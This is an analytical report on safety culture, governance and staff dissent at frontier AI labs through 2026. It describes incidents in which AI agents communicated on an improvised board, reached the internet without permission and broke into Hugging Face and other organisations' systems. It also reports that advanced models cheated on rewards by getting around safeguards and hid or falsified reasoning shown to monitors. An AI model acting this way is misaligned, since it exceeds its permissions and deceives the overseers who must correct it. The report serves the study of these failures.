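Good habits can also decay without anyone deciding to abandon them. Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, called one form of this the normalisation of deviance. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. But each shuttle had come back safely, so NASA and its contractor gradually came to accept the damage. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by recording a model's forbidden behaviour as a known quirk because it had not yet caused harm.

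In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find many preconditions of such disasters in the technology industry, including constant rushing and a culture of "no bad news". They suggest that organisations reward "curmudgeons", people who persistently look for flaws. They reject the idea of existential risk from AI and think it distracts from how accidents happen. But their advice doesn't depend on that judgement, since a company that ignores reports of biased software will probably ignore reports of deceptive software too.

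*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a product of how people, machines and rules interact. On this view, a company can't add a safety culture the way it adds a filter to a model's answers. A new risk officer changes little if managers still promote whoever ships fastest. Dobbe adds that researchers have no simple formula for building a safety culture, and that even a good one can fail under pressure. Aviation is famous for its safety culture, yet Boeing bypassed checks as it rushed to release a competitive new version of the 737, and two of the planes crashed.

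Leveson also warns that reliability is not the same as safety. A lab's staff could run every test in their plan without a mistake, and the plan could still leave out the behaviour that turns out to matter.

### Computing power and staff

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a lab promising resources to safety. The company announced the team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

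Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He also wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never received anything close to 20%.

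Sam Altman replied that he agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was integrating the team's members into its other research groups. In a longer statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and that the future would need "harmony of safety and capabilities".

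John Schulman took over OpenAI's alignment research after Leike and followed him to Anthropic that August, but he spoke much more favourably of OpenAI's leaders than Leike had. The two may have wanted different things from the company, or the situation may have improved after Leike left.

OpenAI's leaders may still have feared superintelligence when the team failed to get the computing power it had been promised. A product team can estimate how much money another thousand chips will earn, but an alignment team can rarely say what harm they will prevent. A worried executive could therefore have a plausible reason to refuse each request and still end up breaking the promise. Office politics may also have contributed. Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, had lost much of his influence after he and other board members dismissed Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned within a week.

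The pledge covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so its share of the total would also have shrunk as the company bought more. If total capacity had doubled every year, that share would have fallen to 2.5% after three years.

When a company spreads its safety staff across other teams, as OpenAI did, those staff see problems earlier, and their colleagues can't assume that a distant team will fix everything. But the dispersed staff have no budget of their own and no manager whose main job is to press for more chips when they run short.

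### Who can delay a training run or release

Worried staff have much more influence if some of them can stop things. Most of what outsiders know about whether they can comes from frontier safety frameworks, which describe how companies will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

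At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decisions and can act without the group. A committee of the board can reverse the leaders' decisions. Anthropic's framework gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives the underlying reports. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils, but a later version mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

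Unlike the rule that anyone can halt operations, these arrangements all give that power to people near the top, who also answer for revenue and the company's competitive position. A reason to give senior leaders the decision is that they can see the whole company, but an engineer who notices something odd at night has to persuade several people before anything stops.

The promises to pause are weak too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI tied for the highest score, 50%, for committing to halt development when safeguards prove inadequate. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so it might not have to pause if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down. Anthropic later removed its promise to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change publicly and at length.

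Decision-making power may also move from people to AI systems. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that senior people still approve major training runs and releases, but that labs already leave most checking of AI agents' work to other AI. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff examine about 50 of them. Further automation is tempting because Claude spends around 80% of a typical session waiting for a person. If nearly all warnings reach a machine first, staff will catch fewer of them, even in a culture where people speak up, and safety will depend more on how cautiously the monitors were configured.

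### What leaders reward

Researchers told Field and colleagues that lab leaders encourage discussion of an intelligence explosion, but it is much easier for a company to talk about a risk than to act on it. Staff learn more about the company's priorities from how it treats an engineer who delays a launch over a problem that turns out to be harmless. If she then misses a promotion, her colleagues probably won't raise their own concerns, even if they are very worried.

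Kroll and colleagues describe how incentives can turn safety work into a ritual, in which people fill in the risk form because the procedure requires it and nobody checks whether the form reduces any risk. Managers tend to move effort towards making the product do more, because safety work seems to add cost and delay. A capabilities researcher who sees this might conclude that safety reviews are useless, but the problem is that nobody can gain anything by taking them seriously.

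Blame has a similar effect. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, much of the press coverage focused on the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and driver supervision, which they attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". Dobbe recommends what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a just culture, in which a company examines mistakes separately from performance reviews, explains how it reaches its judgements, and lets people appeal. An engineer who gave an agent too much access could then report the mistake without hurting her performance review.

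Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policies for speaking up, giving Anthropic 90%, xAI 75% and OpenAI 25%. Almost all the companies outside the top four, which did not include Google DeepMind or Meta, scored 10% or lower. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in its framework, and it also committed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had a whistleblowing policy but did not commit to non-retaliation in its framework. Staff also judge such promises by how the company treats their colleagues, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 could affect its culture whatever the reason for it.

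### Who joins and who leaves

Departures can change a lab's attitudes even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Imagine a lab of constant size where 20% of worried staff and 10% of the others leave each year, and 30% of the people hired to replace them are worried. If *w* is the worried share, it stops changing when as many worried people join as leave:

0.2*w* = 0.3 × (0.2*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*))

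The solution is *w* = 3/17, or about 18%. In a lab of 1,000 people, about 176 would be worried. Each year roughly 35 of them and 82 of the others would leave, and about 35 of the 118 new hires would be worried. A lab that began with 30% worried staff would be down to 22.5% after five years.

Self-selection can have the opposite effect. People who think AGI is close and dangerous may be especially keen to join a lab they consider careful, and may stay because they think their work matters. The share of worried staff can then rise well above 30%, even if they still leave faster than their colleagues.

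| Worried share of hires | Worried staff who leave each year | Others who leave each year | Worried share settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 43% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 75% |

When a lab grows quickly, hiring matters more than departures. If the lab in the second row doubled in size every year, the worried share of its staff would settle at about 28% instead of 18%, because new hires would outnumber the people who had been there long enough to leave. The frontier labs have grown quickly, so the people they recruit have probably shaped their cultures more than the resignations that make the news have.

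No lab publishes these rates, so the direction is uncertain. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left within about a week of each other in February 2026. A handful of departures is weak evidence about a company with thousands of staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. It did not measure why they moved, and pay or interesting work could explain much of it. But if worried people are over-represented among those who moved, Anthropic gains the worried staff that OpenAI loses, and the industry as a whole is no more careful than before.

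The worried share is also only a rough guide to a lab's culture. If all 176 worried people in the example were in one safety team, they might influence the lab less than ten worried people who approve training runs. The lab in the last row might become complacent, because staff who joined for its reputation could struggle to believe that their employer was being reckless.

### What ratings of the labs measure

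Risk culture was among the most neglected subjects in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Eight of the 12 companies received 10% or less for it. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for building risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interviewing them about early signs of danger and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each received 50%, though they had offered very little. Anthropic had promised regular training in information security, and xAI had said it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

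The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer rating that covers more than the frameworks. In it, a panel of independent experts grades nine companies in six areas. One area is governance and accountability, which in earlier editions included whistleblowing policies and companies' records on internal reporting. The institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023 and says it aims to create reputational pressure for higher standards. It therefore has reasons to grade strictly, which makes the ranking of companies more informative than their grades.

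| Lab | Risk governance in framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Executive risk officer | Board-level risk oversight | Overall rank among nine, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 1st (C+) |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 2nd (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 3rd (C) |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 4th |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 7th (F) |

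Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both assessments. The order of the other three is less certain, because Google DeepMind has the lowest governance score of the five but comes third in the index. Anthropic's lead in the index is modest. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, scored 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, which the Future of Life Institute attributes to its broader tests and work with outside testers.

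Since the previous edition, about seven months earlier, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Shared habits seldom change that much so quickly, so some of the movement probably came from new documents or from which companies answered the institute's survey. Only five of the eight companies in the previous edition had returned it, according to Fortune (2025).

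A company's documents can make its safety practices look worse or better than they are. Google DeepMind lost marks when it stopped naming its councils, but the councils may have kept meeting. xAI's 50% score for risk culture depended on a survey it might never conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a commitment existed, not how well anyone carried it out. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make because nobody expects those promises to be tested soon.

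Measuring daily practice would require other evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors interview staff, read governance records and see how a company allocates its computing power. With that access, an auditor could compare what the safety team asked for with what it got, count how many launches the company had postponed in a year, or time how long a junior employee's warning took to reach someone able to act on it. Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024.

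Outsiders have begun to get some of this access. In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later, and its reviewers also had extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A lab that judges its own thresholds can miss such a crossing even if everyone is honest, because the people deciding would also have to slow down if they found one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their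 companies.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the 2026 incidents

The security incidents of summer 2026 are a rare chance to compare a lab's documents with its behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. About six weeks earlier, in late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An outage on the board led OpenAI to declare a security incident on 5 July, but the company needed another week after the break-in to understand what was happening.

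People noticed the problem at least three times, so the failure was not due to a lack of alarms. The on-call staff apparently also had the authority to stop the evaluation. They may have known what colleagues had seen in May and come to regard it as normal, as NASA's engineers did with the damaged seals, or the report may never have reached them. High-reliability organisations try to prevent this by spreading news of anomalies widely, in the hope that it reaches someone who understands it.

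OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It paused some model work, delayed the release of its Astra model and invited outside investigators. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, credited the company with sensible practical improvements but found that it had reflected little on its decision making and safety culture. On the five-step scale, this response was at least reactive. Whether the company moves beyond that depends on how staff handle the next small anomaly.

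The three researchers who conducted the outside investigation had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI confined them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May. It also gave them no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. The investigators could therefore say much about what the agents did, but much less about why the company had been slow to react.

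Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company began searching its past evaluations after OpenAI disclosed an accident on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The response was quick and candid, but the company had not found the cases until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

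The first search missed a fourth case, which dated from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review exposed a case that an internal review had missed, which is a practical argument for the audits that Brundage and colleagues want. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, rather than putting all the blame on the models or the partner that had built the tests.

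These cases don't establish which lab has the better culture, because OpenAI's staff misjudged warnings they had received, while Anthropic's didn't know they had anything to investigate. But Anthropic, which had the highest ratings and a reputation for worried staff, went about seven months without noticing a break-in. People who worry about distant catastrophes can evidently still fail to check whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

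### Attitudes, competition and structure

Competition seems to explain the changes the labs share. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The same four also reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Their staff and leaders have very different reputations on AI risk, so a shared pressure is a more likely cause than each lab changing its mind independently. Competition is not the only possible pressure, though, because all four also deal with the same government.

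Some frameworks make this pressure explicit. Google DeepMind's allows it to consider how much risk a release would add to what competitors have already created, and Anthropic wrote in its 2025 framework that it might lower its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model without them. Each step can look small, but the increases compound. If two labs took turns accepting a tenth more risk than the other, the risk would be about 2.6 times its original level after ten steps. This would resemble the normalisation of deviance, but across an industry instead of within one organisation.

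Attitudes better explain the differences that remain. Anthropic and xAI compete for the same customers, chips and engineers, but Anthropic came first in the index and xAI received an F. Anthropic's founders worried about catastrophe when they designed the company, and they created a trust to oversee it. This also makes attitudes hard to separate from structure, since people with strong views build institutions that then influence employees who joined for the salary.

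A structure can also fail to serve its purpose if the wrong people run it. OpenAI has a non-profit foundation that is supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the board of the company it controls. The report counts Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 as meeting the minimum legal requirement. The Superalignment team had a similar weakness, because its promised share of computing power depended on executives who were free to refuse.

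Five labs are too few to measure how much each cause contributes, especially when most of the measurements come from documents. A law that bound every lab equally would be a useful test because it would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. If the labs then behaved more alike, competition had probably been the main obstacle. If large differences remained, attitudes and structure would explain more of the labs' behaviour. California already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks but also to commit to less in them.

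## How staff act on their concerns: letters, resignations and disputes

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave. A loyal employee may complain because she wants to stay, or may keep quiet and hope that things improve.

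Hirschman also thought that exit and voice affect each other. Managers listen more to someone who could easily leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Frontier labs probably experience both effects, because they compete hard for the same researchers. A worried researcher who moves to a rival lab doesn't slow the industry. Jacob Coxon used both exit and voice when he left the industry altogether and published his reasons.

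### The letters of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing carried no commitments, which made it easy for people with different timelines and remedies to agree. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later cited the statement in a letter reminding Altman that he had called regulation essential.

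More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the June 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. VentureBeat reported that the dangers they listed ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction.

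They asked companies to accept four principles: not to use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks; to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body; to support open criticism; and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI had given them a reason to ask by making departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, as Vox had reported a few weeks earlier. The promise discouraged people from speaking up even after they left. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from it.

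OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring. Mowshowitz summarises his account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the danger of spies stealing the company's models, and that the company questioned him about the Superalignment team's loyalty before dismissing him. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him over his security concerns.

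### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

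The list of signatories on the statement's website grew to 1,171. In early August, the software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324, and Ilya Sutskever had also signed by then.

Several signatories run capabilities research, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Zhao added that frontier labs are very close to AI that can outperform the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. These signatures are some of the strongest evidence that concern inside the labs extends well beyond alignment teams, though research chiefs may think differently from their staff.

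More junior capabilities staff also signed. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories. At least five people from OpenAI listed pretraining as their job, including the lead for pretraining systems. Coxon, who then worked on pretraining at Anthropic, signed six weeks before he resigned. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, and most people from Anthropic gave no specialism, so it doesn't show how many capabilities researchers signed.

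| Employer | Signatories on launch day | Total staff | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Roughly 5,000 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 330 | Under 10,000 | Over 3% |
| Google | 191 | Nearly 200,000 at its parent, Alphabet | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | No comparable figure | – |

These shares are rough. The staff numbers for OpenAI and Alphabet come from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), published five months before the statement, and OpenAI's is an estimate. Anthropic's comes from Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), an unsigned article and a weak source. Google's share means little because most of Alphabet's staff do not work on frontier models. OpenAI's total later reached 394 signatories, or about 4% of its staff if it still had fewer than 10,000. Only 18 first-day signatories came from all other companies combined, so few if any were from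 xAI.

The share of staff who signed the statement is a minimum for support. A low share doesn't show that most staff disagreed, because some will not have seen the statement in time, some dislike petitions, and others may have wanted something stronger.

Signing this statement was also an unusual way for staff to voice concern, because many signatories were agreeing with their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

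By comparison, those who signed the February letter on military AI wanted their employers to adopt limits that the companies had not adopted. An early count found just over 40 signatories from OpenAI and 160 from Google. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had about eight times as many from OpenAI but only slightly more from Google. Stan does not list Google among the companies that endorsed it. The subjects were different and the February count was incomplete, but the pattern suggests that a company's approval greatly affects how many of its staff sign.

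Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the launch-day total, signed anonymously. They may have feared their employer, online abuse or visa problems, so the figure does not measure fear inside the labs.

### Asking for a way to slow down

ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the signatories' request in its headline. They asked for the ability to slow down later, and did not specify a date, a level of capability that should trigger a slowdown, or a company that should go first. A lab's chief scientist could sign and immediately start training a more powerful model without breaking any promise.

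Many of the signatories "don't want a pause", said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Others wanted AI development to slow. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had studied reward models with Schulman, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down".

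The tools could matter a lot if labs want to slow down together but don't trust each other. Suppose two labs each value a joint slowdown at 10 and a race at 4. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the lab that secretly continues gets 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither lab can rely on the other's promise to slow down.

Suppose inspectors can monitor large computing clusters and have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other lab to resume the race. Cheating is then worth 12(1 − *d*) + 4*d*, or 12 − 8*d*. A lab that expects its rival to keep the agreement should keep it too if *d* is above 25%. If a secret lead is worth 18 instead of 12, because the winner could dominate everyone else, inspectors need to catch more than 57% of cheats in time. Fear of what a rival would do with powerful AI therefore makes a slowdown harder to agree on and to enforce.

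Tools that work would have to track more than chips, because a lab could speed up without buying more computing power if AI systems mainly improve software. Inspectors would also need to decide which work counts as capabilities research, a distinction Westover and Sheffield could not draw cleanly.

A promise to stop also needs a clear trigger. OpenAI's safety policy already commits it to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have met that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

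Another reason to sign, Schulman wrote, is that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Each lab would know that the others see the problem, and that the others know it sees the problem too. That can help if a lab would slow down once it was confident that others would, but it helps much less if the lab would rather cheat. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Otherwise labs could use the request for mechanisms as a reason to wait, since any lab can say it would slow down if somebody had built them.

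### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and later called this a "breach of trust" unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

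Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and each gave a different account.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said a manager told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was inventing procedures during the investigation because nothing like it had happened before.

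Wang, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, says she came up with its use of the word "pacing". OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access, but it did not. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working with other labs on commitments to keep models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check that text for signs of deception. Competition could push labs towards models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says senior staff supported the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything outside the company. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests.

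All three deny leaking information to a news site that had written in September about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI did not publish the details.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may break a rule on handling information while doing useful safety work, and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need the policy as it stood at the time, the messages, and a record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by product staff, none of which is public.

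The effect on open disagreement is also uncertain. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew what could get them dismissed. They presumably still know people at OpenAI, but they also have a stake in the answer. No survey has compared staff's willingness to object before and after the dismissals. Unclear rules are likely to discourage more than the conduct they are meant to prevent, because cautious employees avoid anything that might break them. The letter's most practical request was therefore for OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

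People at OpenAI kept talking to reporters after the dismissals, but they did so anonymously, perhaps because they were afraid.

### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that the companies had found them difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

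The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Balesni had been trying to prevent this second problem, the loss of monitorability.

Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

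Anonymous sources can describe things they would be fired for saying under their own names, but readers can't tell whether they are pretraining researchers, evaluators or office staff with second-hand knowledge. Some of those who described the debate worked outside the companies. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Two dozen well-placed sources are good evidence that a serious argument was happening, but they can't show that most staff, or most capabilities researchers, shared the alarm.

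In their quoted replies, neither company disputed the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

Anthropic's first point is right, since OpenAI's agents were in internal use when they broke into Hugging Face. If labs stop releasing their strongest models, outsiders will also depend more on staff for information. Customers and independent researchers, who find many faults in public models, won't be able to test these ones, so only employees and invited evaluators will be able to find their faults. Protection for people who speak up will therefore matter more.

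### What the companies did next

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for frontier labs. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

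A fixed wait would matter more as AI research got faster. If a lab took 120 days to build each generation of models, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the cycle would take 120 days, four times as long as without the rule. A lab could make only about four such advances a year, however fast AI became. But the rule's effect would depend on how "much stronger" was defined, because a lab might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

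Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Mills reports that Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Such limits would address the labs' fear of slowing down alone, but they would need a law or an agreement that companies could verify.

The companies acted sooner on outside evaluators, because each could let them in without waiting for its rivals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can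 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators don't depend on the lab for a salary or shares, so they can be franker than staff. But they still depend on it for access, and the lab can end their voluntary agreement, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Redactions can also hide a great deal, as they did in METR's October report on Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
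|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 28 July | Lab staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Altman promises evaluators ongoing, employee-like access |
| 1 October | The dismissals at OpenAI become public |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces access for METR staff |
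| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four evaluators |

Some of these dates count against a simple account in which staff pressure changed company policy. Nearly eight weeks before its staff signed the statement, Anthropic had already asked for a way to pause. Altman promised access for evaluators before the dismissals, so the protest over the dismissals can't have led to the promise and at most made it harder to drop. Korbak and his colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It did not, but it might have kept its promise even without the protest.

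Managers may also have influenced staff. OpenAI helped word the statement, and an executive who already wants government action benefits when hundreds of employees ask for it.

Comparing companies doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most signatories, and both let evaluators in. But models from both had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, which would have put the companies under pressure to accept scrutiny even if no employee had signed. Internal messages showing why executives acted when they did would be much better evidence, as would a case in which staff demanded something their leaders opposed and then got it. The dates are consistent with staff having sped up changes that their leaders already favoured.

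Anthropic staff other than the founders will receive a special class of shares with votes on certain limited matters, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust that oversees the company. That power could protect the company's mission if the trustees neglected it, but it could also help people with valuable shares resist a trust that wanted the company to slow down.

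### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics regard the labs' warnings as marketing, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The companies' other behaviour gives this charge some support. Amodei wants the government to slow the process of AI improving AI, but Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing presents this process to investors as the core of its business plan and states that the company would lose to its rivals without it.

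But Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, which is not what one would expect if fear sold shares. Warnings can also be expensive. Nolan reports that US government restrictions took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market for several weeks in mid-2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged it similarly capable. A company that only wanted attention would have safer ways to get it. Marketing also doesn't explain why people like Coxon gave up unvested shares, or why sources spoke anonymously and against their employers' wishes.

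A different charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, often through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, since safety rules often have fixed costs. If evaluators and testing cost $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half.

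Anthropic has also asked for policies that would help it directly. Willison notes that shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the company called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In the same document, Anthropic denied ever advocating a ban on models whose weights anyone can download.

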